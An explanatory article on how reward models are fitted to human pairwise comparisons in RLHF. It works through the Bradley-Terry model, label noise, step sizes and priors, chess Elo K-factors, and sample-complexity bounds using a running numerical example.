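# Learning reward models from few human judgements: sample efficiency and robustness to bad feedback

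## How does a reward model learn from human comparisons?

A reward model is a scoring function that developers fit to human judgements and then use in place of a human judge while training an AI system. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses people would like better. Developers use reward models when nobody can write a formula for the goal. For example, no formula defines a faithful summary or a helpful answer, but most people can read two summaries and pick the one they prefer.

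Training a system this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards outputs that score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. About a decade later, RLHF had become a central part of how companies train language models.

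The procedure has three steps: collect comparisons, fit the reward model, and train the policy, which is the system that produces the responses. A comparison, or label, is one human judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

### From choices to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a clear early example for language models, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. For each post, they drew summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the original human author, and paid people to choose the better one in each pair. They then took a language model they had already fine-tuned on summaries, added an output layer that gives a single number, and trained the model to predict which summary people had picked.

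To get from choices to numbers, they needed an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, of the reward gap r(A) − r(B). A gap of zero gives a 50% probability that A is preferred, a gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

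The running example will be a pair of responses in which people prefer A to B with probability 0.7. Solving the formula for the gap gives ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. This is a fairly ordinary case in which A is better, but not so much better that everyone sees it.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters until the observed choices become as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. In practice developers minimise the logistic loss, which for each comparison is

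loss = −ln σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)),

averaged over the dataset. In the running example, a reward model with the correct gap of 0.85 has a loss of 0.36 on each label that favours A and 1.20 on each label that favours B. If 70 of 100 people choose A, the average is 0.61, and no other gap gives a lower one. A reward model with a gap of 3 would fit the 70 labels better but pay so heavily on the other 30 that its average loss would be 0.95. So the minority labels do useful work, because they keep the fitted gap from growing past what people's choices support.

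The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so the model can learn only those differences. Scores of 2.00 and 1.15 fit the running example as well as −100.00 and −100.85. The constant added to the scores can even vary from prompt to prompt, since each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The shift doesn't affect choices among responses to one prompt, but comparisons alone cannot show whether the preferred response was good, or whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

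A reward gap of 0.85 between options A and B means only that people choose A 70% of the time, so a small difference in quality seen by careful judges can produce the same gap as a large difference seen by careless ones.

### Training the policy under a KL penalty

Once the reward model exists, developers train the policy to score well under it, with a charge for straying too far from where it started. For a response y to a prompt x, Stiennon and colleagues used the total reward

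R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the new policy gives to the response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference policy, which in this paper is the model before reinforcement learning. The average of the logarithm over the new policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, and β controls how strongly that divergence is penalized. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

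The weight β strongly affects how often the policy produces the preferred response. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses and the reference policy produces each half the time. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty then produces A and B at odds of exp(0.85/β) to 1. With β = 1 the odds are 7 to 3, the same split as in people's choices. With β = 0.1 they are about 4,800 to 1. A small β turns a mild human preference into a near-certain choice, and does the same to a mild preference that the reward model got wrong.

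Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They collected human-written demonstrations before any comparisons and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them to get their reference policy. After the full training process, people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

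### Why labels are scarce

Early experiments used very few labels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They used 700 human comparisons for each robotics task, 5,500 for each game, and 900 to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the United States minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in one Atari run.

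Judging text takes much longer. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, 29 professional annotators each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every twelve minutes.

General-purpose datasets have grown, but specialised tasks get far less data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, contains 40,476 samples labelled by over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) collected 233,319 comparisons in five countries. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) has 1,350 response pairs, with 3,516 annotations in total, on whether an AI agent had disclosed private information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, and 87 people supplied the 821 judgements,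 out of 972, that passed quality checks. For their reward model, which weighed just twelve features, the researchers used only the 291 pairs with a clear preference.

The number of comparisons can also overstate how much information a dataset contains. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Each response appears in several pairs, so 36 pairs from one ranking contain much less information than 36 pairs from different prompts. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

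Even the largest of these collections covers only a small fraction of the prompts and responses that a deployed language model has to handle, so the reward model has to extrapolate to nearly all of them.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Human labels are noisy as well as few. Researchers usually measure the noise by giving two people the same pairs of responses and counting how often they choose the same response, but this agreement rate is easy to misread.

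Suppose each person picks the better response with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, which happens with probability p², and also when both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)². So

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

In the running example, two people who are each right 70% of the time (p = 0.7) will agree on only 58% of such pairs (0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58). Solving the formula for p turns a measured agreement rate into a rough accuracy, as in the last column below. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, includes a human check on 300 random samples. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set of 1,331 pairs of legal answers, includes a double-blind check on 5% of them, so its figure is based on fewer than 70 pairs.

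| Source | Who judged the same pair | Agreement | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% | 0.84 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A labeler and a researcher | 77% | 0.87 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labelers who produced training data | 72.6% | 0.84 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labelers who did not | 77.3% | 0.87 |
| *TaP* | Two annotators | almost 80% | 0.89 |
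| Tamber and colleagues | Two annotators | 78.1% | 0.87 |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Two annotators | about 80% | 0.89 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | One person, three days apart | 68.0% | 0.80 |

The accuracies in the last column are probably too high, because real datasets mix easy pairs with hard ones. If people all chose correctly on half the pairs and guessed at random on the rest, they would agree 75% of the time and be right 75% of the time, but the formula would give an accuracy of 85%. Labelers can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation project in which labelers gave good ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. In the InstructGPT project, labelers who had passed a screening test agreed with each other less often than those who hadn't taken it, but this isn't a good reason to think that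 screening made them less accurate.

Agreement figures also depend on how the data were selected. Tamber and colleagues showed people only pairs in which a majority of AI judges had already found one response better, which removes many close calls. Wang and colleagues report a very high agreement score of 0.89 on a different scale (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They calculated it after keeping the three most similar annotations for each sample and discarding samples where even those three were far apart. The score describes the cleaned dataset well but doesn't estimate how often two people would agree on a new pair.

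The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are the most informative, because differences of taste between people cannot explain the inconsistency. Ten participants saw the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 59% of those they had rated "slightly better". The second figure is close to the 58% in the running example, but it comes from only 29 cases, so the match could easily be luck. The difference between the two rates is still in the direction the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with choices becoming more random as the gap between responses shrinks.

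That model leaves out some kinds of error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a constant 10% chance that a person answers at random, because attention can lapse even when the choice is obvious. Other labels are wrong because someone reversed them on purpose. Some comparisons also have no single right answer. *Whose Gold?* (2026) covers a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts, and the two groups disagreed substantially on individual items.

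### How little one label carries

Information theory puts a number on the value of a noisy label. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A judge who is right with probability p leaves some of that question open, and the remaining uncertainty is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A label therefore carries at most 1 − H(p) bits. For p = 0.7 this is 1 − 0.88, or about 0.12 bits. A judge who is right 90% of the time supplies up to 0.53 bits, over four times as much, and one who is right 60% of the time supplies up to 0.03. A label reaches this limit when A and B looked equally likely to win beforehand, and adds less when it confirms what the reward model already predicted.

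At 0.12 bits each, at least nine labels are needed to carry a single bit. Even then the question stays open. If nine independent judges vote on the pair in the running example, the majority picks the wrong response about one time in ten. (How many labels a whole reward model needs is a harder matter, because labels on one pair also inform the scores of others.)

By the same arithmetic, if all 233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected were as noisy as the running example, together they could carry at most about 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes. That is too little information to determine from scratch the 6 billion parameters of the reward models Ouyang and colleagues used, but developers start from a language model that has already learned a great deal from ordinary text. From the labels, the model mostly learns which of the distinctions it can already draw are important to people.

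### Measuring what goes wrong

A reward model matters because of the choices it leads to, so theorists measure its failure by how much reward those choices lose. They assume a true reward function, which the reward model only estimates, and compare the true reward of the learned policy with that of the best available policy.

Suboptimality is the true reward lost by using the final learned policy instead of the best policy. In the running example, a policy that always picks B has a suboptimality of 0.85, and one that picks B one time in five has a suboptimality of 0.17.

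Regret is the true reward lost during learning, summed over every choice. A learner that picks B fifty times before switching permanently to A has a regret of about 42, although its final suboptimality is zero. Regret is the natural measure when real users receive the responses during training. If all the labels are collected in advance and users see only the finished policy's responses, suboptimality is the measure to use.

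Both quantities depend on chance, because another set of equally honest labels would have produced a different policy. A theorem can therefore bound either the average loss over all the label sets that might have come up, or the loss in all but a small fraction δ of them. The second kind of bound is usually written "with probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality is at most ε", where ε is the loss that the designer will tolerate. With δ = 0.05, the bound may fail in up to one training run out of twenty.

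Two learners, each trained many times on fresh labels, can have the same average regret but different risks of a bad run. Suppose one has a regret of exactly 10 in every run, while the other has a regret of 1 in 99 runs out of 100 and 901 in the remaining run. Both average 10. At δ = 0.05, a guarantee may fail in up to 5% of runs, so the second learner's guaranteed regret is 1, a tenth of the first's. At δ = 0.001, the guarantee has to cover the bad runs too, and the second learner's guaranteed regret rises to 901. A developer who trains and deploys a single reward model gets the regret of one run, which may be far worse than the average.

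## How far should a few judgements move the model?

A developer can update a reward model after every label, moving it towards the answer the person gave. The step size sets how far it moves. With large steps, the model can learn from a few labels, but a few wrong labels can also make it badly wrong. The running example, in which people choose A over B 70% of the time, is small enough to work through by hand.

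### One label, one step

Treat the reward gap g between A and B as the only quantity to learn. Let y be 1 if a person chooses A and 0 if they choose B, and let p = σ(g) be the probability of A that the model currently predicts. For either label, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to g is p − y. Gradient descent moves g against the slope, scaled by the step size η:

new g = old g + η (y − p).

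A label to which the model gave a high probability hardly moves the gap, while one to which it gave a very low probability moves it by nearly η. In a full reward model, the same error, y − p, scales the change in every parameter, so a label on one pair also shifts the scores of other responses with similar features. A few thousand comparisons can therefore inform millions of unseen pairs, but the effect of a wrong label spreads in the same way.

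Suppose the gap starts at zero and the first three people all choose B. This happens with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. With a step size of 1, the gap moves to −0.50, −0.88 and then −1.17, and the model gives A a 24% chance. With a step size of 0.1, the gap ends at −0.15 and the model gives A a 46% chance.

Both models now score B above A, but the size of the error strongly affects the policy. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and the KL weight β is 0.1, the best policy under the first model produces B at odds of about 120,000 to 1. Under the second, the odds are about 4 to 1. At a rate of 2.7%, about 270 of every 10,000 pairs like this one, each with three labels, would start this way.

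### Recovery, and the noise that remains

Large steps also undo mistakes quickly. Near the true gap of 0.85, the predicted probability changes by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for each unit of gap, so an average label removes a fraction 0.21η of the remaining error. The error falls by about two-thirds over 5 labels with a step size of 1, and over 48 labels with a step size of 0.1. (This assumes that labels on the pair keep arriving, which may fail if the learner also chooses what people compare next.)

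The same arithmetic applies to a learner whose gap starts at zero. If we replace each label with its average value, 0.7, ten labels move the gap to 0.78 with a step size of 1, but only to 0.18 with a step size of 0.1.

With the large step, the estimate never settles, because each new label pushes it up or down however many came before. In a linear approximation, the variance of these fluctuations is η / (2 − 0.21η), which gives a standard deviation of about 0.75 for a step size of 1 and 0.22 for a step size of 0.1. Allowing for the curve of the logistic function raises the first figure to roughly 0.8. The model then ranks the wrong response higher about 12% of the time, even after thousands of honest labels, whereas with the smaller step it almost never does.

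The order of the labels also matters. After two labels for A and one for B, the fast learner is at 0.59 if the B label came first and at 0.17 if it came last.

### Fitting all the labels at once

A batch fit applies maximum likelihood to all the labels together, so their order doesn't matter. If k of n people choose A, the maximum-likelihood gap is ln(k/(n − k)). Two votes to one for A gives a gap of 0.69.

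When all three votes agree, however, the formula divides by zero. A larger gap always fits the votes better, so the fitted gap is infinite. In the running example, three people agree 37% of the time (34.3% for A, 2.7% for B), so the fit fails that often. With five labels it fails 17% of the time, and with nine it fails 4% of the time.

Statisticians have long studied this problem. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes how to analyse an experiment when some estimates do not exist. Finite estimates require a chain of wins from every item to every other. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) fits team strengths to 262 NBA games from the start of the 2014–15 season. Its plot of maximum-likelihood estimates has no point for the Philadelphia 76ers, who had not yet won a game.

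Reward modelling is particularly vulnerable to a single wrong label, because people often judge a given pair only once. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first and second responses 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. With probability 0.27, they prefer the third response in that single comparison, and maximum likelihood then estimates its reward as infinitely higher than the first's. The other 1,000 comparisons can't correct this error, because none of them involves the third response.

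A neural network's reward gaps stay finite because the network shares information between responses and stops training after a finite time. But more training on the same labels keeps widening the gaps. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on labels simulated from a larger reward model. With ordinary fitting, the models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data.

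Batch fitting can also put the wrong response ahead by chance. The majority favours B 21.6% of the time after three labels, 16.3% after five and 9.9% after nine. No method can pick the better response more reliably than the majority if these labels are the only evidence about the pair and nothing favours either response in advance. The remedies below limit the size of the lead the model gives to whichever response is ahead.

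### Adding imaginary votes

A prior specifies which gaps are plausible before anyone has voted. Maximum likelihood in effect treats all gaps as equally plausible. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) identifies this as the cause of the infinite estimates, since nearly all possible values are enormous. It proposes a prior that has the same effect as giving every player two fictitious games, one won and one lost.

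For a single pair, this is equivalent to adding one imaginary vote for A and one for B. Three real votes for A then make the count four to one, so the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. The table compares the methods after three labels.

| Three labels | Probability | Step size 1 | Step size 0.1 | Maximum likelihood | With imaginary votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for A | 34.3% | 1.17 | 0.15 | infinite | 1.39 |
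| Two for A | 44.1% | 0.17 to 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Two for B | 18.9% | −0.59 to −0.17 | −0.05 | −0.69 | −0.41 |
| All for B | 2.7% | −1.17 | −0.15 | minus infinity | −1.39 |

Statisticians have several versions of this correction. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) compares methods that add a penalty term to each item's count of wins, which keeps the estimates finite even for items that won or lost every comparison. For a single pair, the Jeffreys prior used in the basketball example is equivalent to adding half an imaginary vote to each side. Three unanimous votes then give a gap of ln 7, or about 1.95.

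Adding more imaginary votes protects the estimate better against wrong labels but slows learning. If 70% of labels favour A, the estimate reaches half the true gap after about two labels with one imaginary vote each way, and after about 22 with ten each way. With ten each way, three wrong labels move the estimated gap only to −0.26. The delay is worst when the true gap is large. If 99 of 100 people choose A, even one imaginary vote each way cuts the estimate from 4.6 to 3.9.

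Stopping training early has a similar effect, which helps explain why developers often train reward models for only one pass. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all responses start with equal rewards, one gradient step over the whole dataset gives each response a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their example, the best response ends up about 460 units ahead of the third, whichever way the single label went. The rule is crude, though, because a response that won 60 of 100 comparisons, for a net score of 20, would rank above one that won 10 out of 10.

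Their own method softens the labels during training by replacing each one, after each pass, with a weighted average of its old value and the model's prediction. With suitable settings, the label on a rarely compared pair drifts to 0.5 before the gap has moved far, while a frequently compared pair reaches the correct gap before its label reaches 0.5. Training has to stop at the right time, because the process settles only at a gap of zero and a label of 0.5. In the simplified model they analyse, training for too long would therefore erase what the reward model had learned.

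### Smaller steps as evidence builds up

A learner that updates after each label can get most of the benefit of a batch fit by starting with large steps and then shrinking them, but the schedule is easy to get wrong. Steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on add up to only 1.64, so an estimate that starts at zero could never reach a gap of 2.2, however many labels supported it. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have no such limit, but they are still too small in the running example. By the linear approximation, about a third of the initial error would remain after 100 labels and an eighth after 10,000. Steps of about 4.8/n on the nth label would do much better in the long run, but they make the first few moves very large. The figure 4.8 (1/0.21) also depends on the gap that the learner is trying to find.

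Another option is to keep the step size fixed and report the average of the estimates instead of the latest one. Averaging 100 estimates from the learner with a step size of 1 reduces the standard deviation from about 0.8 to about 0.22, close to what an efficient batch fit would achieve with 100 labels. The average must leave out the first estimates, which still reflect the starting point, so averaging helps little with only ten labels.

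Averaging also leaves a small bias. Once the fluctuations settle into a steady pattern, the average move must be zero, so the average predicted probability is exactly 0.7. But the logistic function flattens out at large gaps, so the average gap must exceed 0.85 to compensate. The average gap is about 0.95 with a step size of 1, and 0.86 with a step size of 0.1. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, prove more generally, for many players, that fixed-step ratings are biased but their average predicted result is still correct. Their bounds on the squared bias and variance of the ratings are both proportional to the step size. They also show that the averaged ratings come close to the true ones with high probability, at a rate that matches a known guarantee for maximum likelihood up to a logarithmic factor.

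Bayesian updating calculates the step size from the evidence. In this example, the learner starts with a normal prior on the gap, with mean 0 and variance 1, and approximates its updated belief after each label with another normal distribution. Each label then moves the estimate by v(y − p), where v is the new variance, and 1/v grows by p(1 − p) with every label. The first step size is 0.8. Near the true gap, it falls to 0.1 after about 43 labels and to 0.045 after 100. The learner therefore starts almost as fast as the one with a step size of 1, but later takes smaller steps than the one with a step size of 0.1.

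Three wrong labels take this learner to −0.87, and it recovers slowly. After ten more labels at the average value of 0.7, its gap is only 0.13, while the learner with a fixed step size of 1 is back at 0.70. But a small gap fits the thirteen labels so far, seven for A and six for B. The fixed-step learner gets closer to the truth because the first three labels now have little effect on its estimate, and three correct labels would have lost their effect just as quickly.

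### The K-factor in chess

Chess federations have argued for decades about the same choice, how far each result should move a player's rating. In the system Arpad Elo developed in 1959, a player's rating changes after each game by K times the difference between the actual and predicted score. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that this is the gradient step above, with K as the step size.

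On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 1 in the Bradley-Terry formula is about 174 points. Both players' ratings move after a game, so if both have K = 10, the gap between them is updated with a step size of about 0.12. With K = 40, the step size is about 0.46.

The regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, combine several of the remedies. K is 40 for a new player's first 30 games, then 20, and drops permanently to 10 once the player's rating reaches 2400. Juniors keep K = 40 until the end of the year in which they turn 18, as long as they stay below 2300. The schedule decreases to a floor above zero, so ratings can keep tracking players as they improve or decline.

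FIDE also calculates a whole month's rating changes from the ratings at the start of the month, and reduces K if K times the number of games would exceed 700. By the Elo formula, a month of games against equal opponents corrects a player's whole rating error on average when that product is almost exactly 700, and overshoots when it is larger.

The infinite estimate also appears in FIDE's rulebook, which describes the rating difference for a perfect score as "necessarily indeterminate" and lists it as 800 points. For new players, FIDE adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. A newcomer who beats five 1800-rated opponents is then treated as scoring 6 out of 7 and gets an initial rating of 2109. Without the draws, the formula would give 2600, which FIDE would cut to its maximum initial rating of 2200.

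An analysis published by the chess news site ChessBase recalculated ratings for 1994 to 2001 under many formulas and found that K = 24 predicted established players' future games best. At the time, FIDE used K = 10 for top players. In 2009 FIDE decided to make its ratings change faster, but then hesitated. ChessBase's *Rating debate* (2009) reports that the grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja criticised the delay and that Jeff Sonas made a statistical case for K = 24. In ChessBase's *Nunn on the K-factor* (2009), the grandmaster John Nunn saw no real evidence that K = 20 would be more accurate and warned of the risks of changing. The top players' K is still 10. Sonas's side had the better kind of evidence, because predicting future games tests a rating directly, but the best K depends on how quickly the sampled players' strength was changing.

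The case for a fixed K is much weaker when the items being rated don't change. Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, credit David Aldous with proving in 2017 that the distribution of Elo ratings settles while individual ratings keep moving. A fixed version of a language model doesn't improve between votes, so this movement is noise. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a public ranking of language models with over 130,000 votes at the time, switched from online Elo to a batch Bradley-Terry fit and reported "significantly more stable ratings". Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise replaced the one-at-a-time update with maximum likelihood to make such rankings consistent.

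### One pass through preference data

Refitting the model to all the labels whenever new ones arrive takes more and more computation, because each refit has to go through the whole history. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator that uses each comparison once and then discards it, while keeping a record of how much evidence it has processed.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features, such as the outputs of a language model's last hidden layer. Let θ be the list of weights and z the difference between the features of the two responses, so that the gap is θ·z. The update is

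new θ = old θ + η H⁻¹ (y − p) z,

followed by a projection that keeps the weights within a set limit. H is a matrix that starts at λ times the identity and grows by about p(1 − p)zzᵀ with each comparison. The learner therefore takes small steps in directions where it already has many labels, and larger ones where it has few. With a single weight and η = λ = z = 1, this is almost exactly the Bayesian update above. Mathematicians class it as a form of online mirror descent.

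Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated gap for any pair, after any number n of comparisons, is at most a constant times

√d · (ln(n/δ))² · √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The last factor measures how little evidence there is about this kind of pair. If all the labels concern one pair like the running example, this factor shrinks roughly as 1/√(0.21n), so ignoring the logarithm, four times as many labels halve the bound. The bound improves on an earlier one for maximum likelihood by the square root of the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). That is a factor of about 10 if some pairs are as clear-cut as 99 to 1. Both bounds are upper limits on the error, so the comparison doesn't show that maximum likelihood is less accurate.

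The theorem's constants are also very conservative. With one feature and all the limits set to 1, the prescribed λ is about 560, and the first label moves the gap by only 0.002. It would take about 2,650 labels like those in the running example for the evidence to outweigh λ. So the theorem supports the form of the update, but a developer with few labels would have to choose much less conservative settings and give up the formal guarantee.

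Li and colleagues tested their one-pass method on features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, with d = 4,096. On 30,000 comparisons it reached higher accuracy than ordinary stochastic gradient training, with the clearest advantage below 10,000. In another test, both methods received 6,400 randomly chosen comparisons, and the baseline retrained on its stored data as new labels came in. In this test the one-pass method mainly saved computing time, taking 1,456 seconds instead of 4,876. Its accuracy was 69.0% and the baseline's was 69.5%, a difference within the variation between runs.

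Both the theory and the saving depend on the features staying fixed. Developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features, so H no longer accurately measures how much evidence the model has about a new pair.

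## How many comparisons does reward learning need?

The simplest case to analyse is a fixed dataset, in which developers collect all the comparisons before fitting the reward model. If the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the typical error in the fitted reward gaps is proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the comparisons needed for the same accuracy.

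The standard statement of this result for RLHF comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, an earlier paper by the team behind *Iterative Data Smoothing*. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ satisfy

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n).

Here θ* is the list of true weights, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C depends on how large the rewards can be, but not on n, d or δ. The theorem limits the weights to a bounded set, which rules out the infinite estimates that unanimous votes would otherwise produce.

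The left-hand side is a distance, calculated as the root-mean-square difference between the fitted and true gaps over all pairs in the dataset. A distance of 0.2 means that the fitted gaps are typically off by about 0.2 on the pairs people compared. If a feature never differed within any pair, its weight could be badly wrong without affecting this distance, which is one reason a policy built on a well-fitted model can still choose badly.

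### Noise in the slope, divided by curvature

The proof uses the slope and curvature of the logistic loss at the true weights. If the labels matched their true probabilities exactly, the average loss would have a slope of zero there. Real labels are noisy, so the slope is slightly different from zero and the loss is lowest at some other weights. The flatter the loss, the farther a given error in the slope moves this lowest point. The error in the weights is therefore roughly the noise in the slope divided by the curvature.

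For the single pair in the running example, each label adds a random error with variance p(1 − p) = 0.21 to the slope, so the average over n labels has a standard deviation of √(0.21/n). The curvature is also 0.21, which statisticians call the Fisher information of one label. Dividing the standard deviation by the curvature gives a standard error of 1/√(0.21n) for the gap, which is 0.49 after 20 labels and 0.22 after 100. After 20 labels, the true gap of 0.85 is less than two standard errors from zero, and the labels favour B 1.7% of the time and tie 3.1% of the time.

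With d features, the estimated slope has errors in d directions, and the squared errors add. If every label carried information of 0.21, the typical error in a gap would be √(d/(0.21n)) for large n. Solving this formula for n gives the number of comparisons in the table.

| Features | For a typical error of 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 120 | 480 |
| 12 | 230 | 1,400 | 5,700 |
| 1,000 | 19,000 | 120,000 | 480,000 |
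| 4,096 | 78,000 | 490,000 | 2.0 million |

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used 12 features and 291 pairs. By this formula, its typical error would be about 0.44, around half the gap in the running example. Li and colleagues used 4,096 features. With that many features, even Zhang and colleagues' 233,319 comparisons would leave a typical error of 0.29.

The formula is too optimistic when labels are scarce relative to features, because some choice of weights may then fit every label perfectly, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) reviews the known results. For normally distributed features and large d, whether the estimate exists depends on a sharp threshold in the ratio of labels to features. If the labels were coin flips,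 the threshold would be two labels per feature, a result that goes back to Thomas Cover in 1965. Stronger preferences raise the threshold, because the labels then match the true weights more closely.

### Why no other method does much better

No method of fitting a reward model can improve on maximum likelihood's rate in general. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) studied d items, each with its own score, and n comparisons fixed in advance. They proved that for any method there are true scores for which the average squared error is at least a constant times d/n. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate.

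The proof of the lower bound uses many sets of scores that are far enough apart for a mistake to matter, but predict such similar labels that n comparisons cannot reliably tell them apart. A method that beat the bound could reliably identify the right set from those comparisons, so no such method exists. Zhu and colleagues note that a similar argument works when scores depend on features. They also prove that, for a given level of coverage, the suboptimality of any learned policy is at least proportional to √(d/n) in the worst case. *Ranking with Features* (2018) derives another lower bound for Bradley-Terry scores that depend on features.

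Asking people for numerical scores wouldn't change the rate either. Shah and colleagues show that scores and comparisons differ only by a constant factor, even though a comparison carries at most one bit and a score seems to carry much more.

Constant factors can be large, though. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) studies a related model, in which judges report the size of each difference with noise of variance σ², and shows that the best achievable squared error lies between 0.00013 and 0.68 times dσ²/n. These limits differ by a factor of more than 5,000, so if the upper limit guaranteed a given accuracy with 500,000 labels, the lower limit would rule out only datasets of fewer than about 100. Bounds of this kind are good at predicting how the number of labels grows with d and the required accuracy, but large-sample formulas like the one behind the table are more useful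 for predicting the number itself.

These rates also depend on the Bradley-Terry formula being right. Under that formula, reward gaps add up, so if A leads B by 0.85 and B leads C by 0.85, then A leads C by 1.70, and people would choose A over C 85% of the time even if nobody has compared the two. A chain of comparisons linking all the items is therefore enough to learn every gap, given enough labels. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that this can fail when items have an underlying order but no reward gaps that add up. Some linked designs then never give the right answer, however many labels people supply, because they contain a large group of items that nobody compares with each other directly.

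### The price of insurance against bad luck

In the theorem, δ appears only inside a logarithm, which is added to d. Lowering the guarantee's failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million replaces ln 20 ≈ 3.0 with ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8. This raises the bound by about 0.5% with 1,000 features and about 35% with 10.

The actual error grows somewhat more than the bound does. Chardon and colleagues cite the classical result that, for large samples, 2n times the excess logistic loss of the maximum-likelihood fit follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables. Under this distribution, the error exceeded once in a million runs is about 7% larger than the error exceeded once in twenty when d = 1,000, and about 60% larger when d = 10. The theorem's constant C is large enough to cover both cases, so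 the ratio of two bounds understates the ratio of the errors.

To cancel out the larger error, a developer would need about 14% more labels with 1,000 features, and about 2.6 times as many with 10. For the single pair in the running example, it would take about six times as many. Insurance is cheap in large models because the noise is spread over many directions, and it is very unlikely to be bad in most of them at once. (The total error is also larger in such models, so the premium is small only in proportion.)

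All of this holds when the choice of data doesn't depend on earlier labels. In a fixed dataset, the other labels dilute a misleading one because they are collected regardless of what it says. But if a learner uses its current estimates to choose what people compare next, misleading early labels can stop it from collecting the labels that would correct those estimates.

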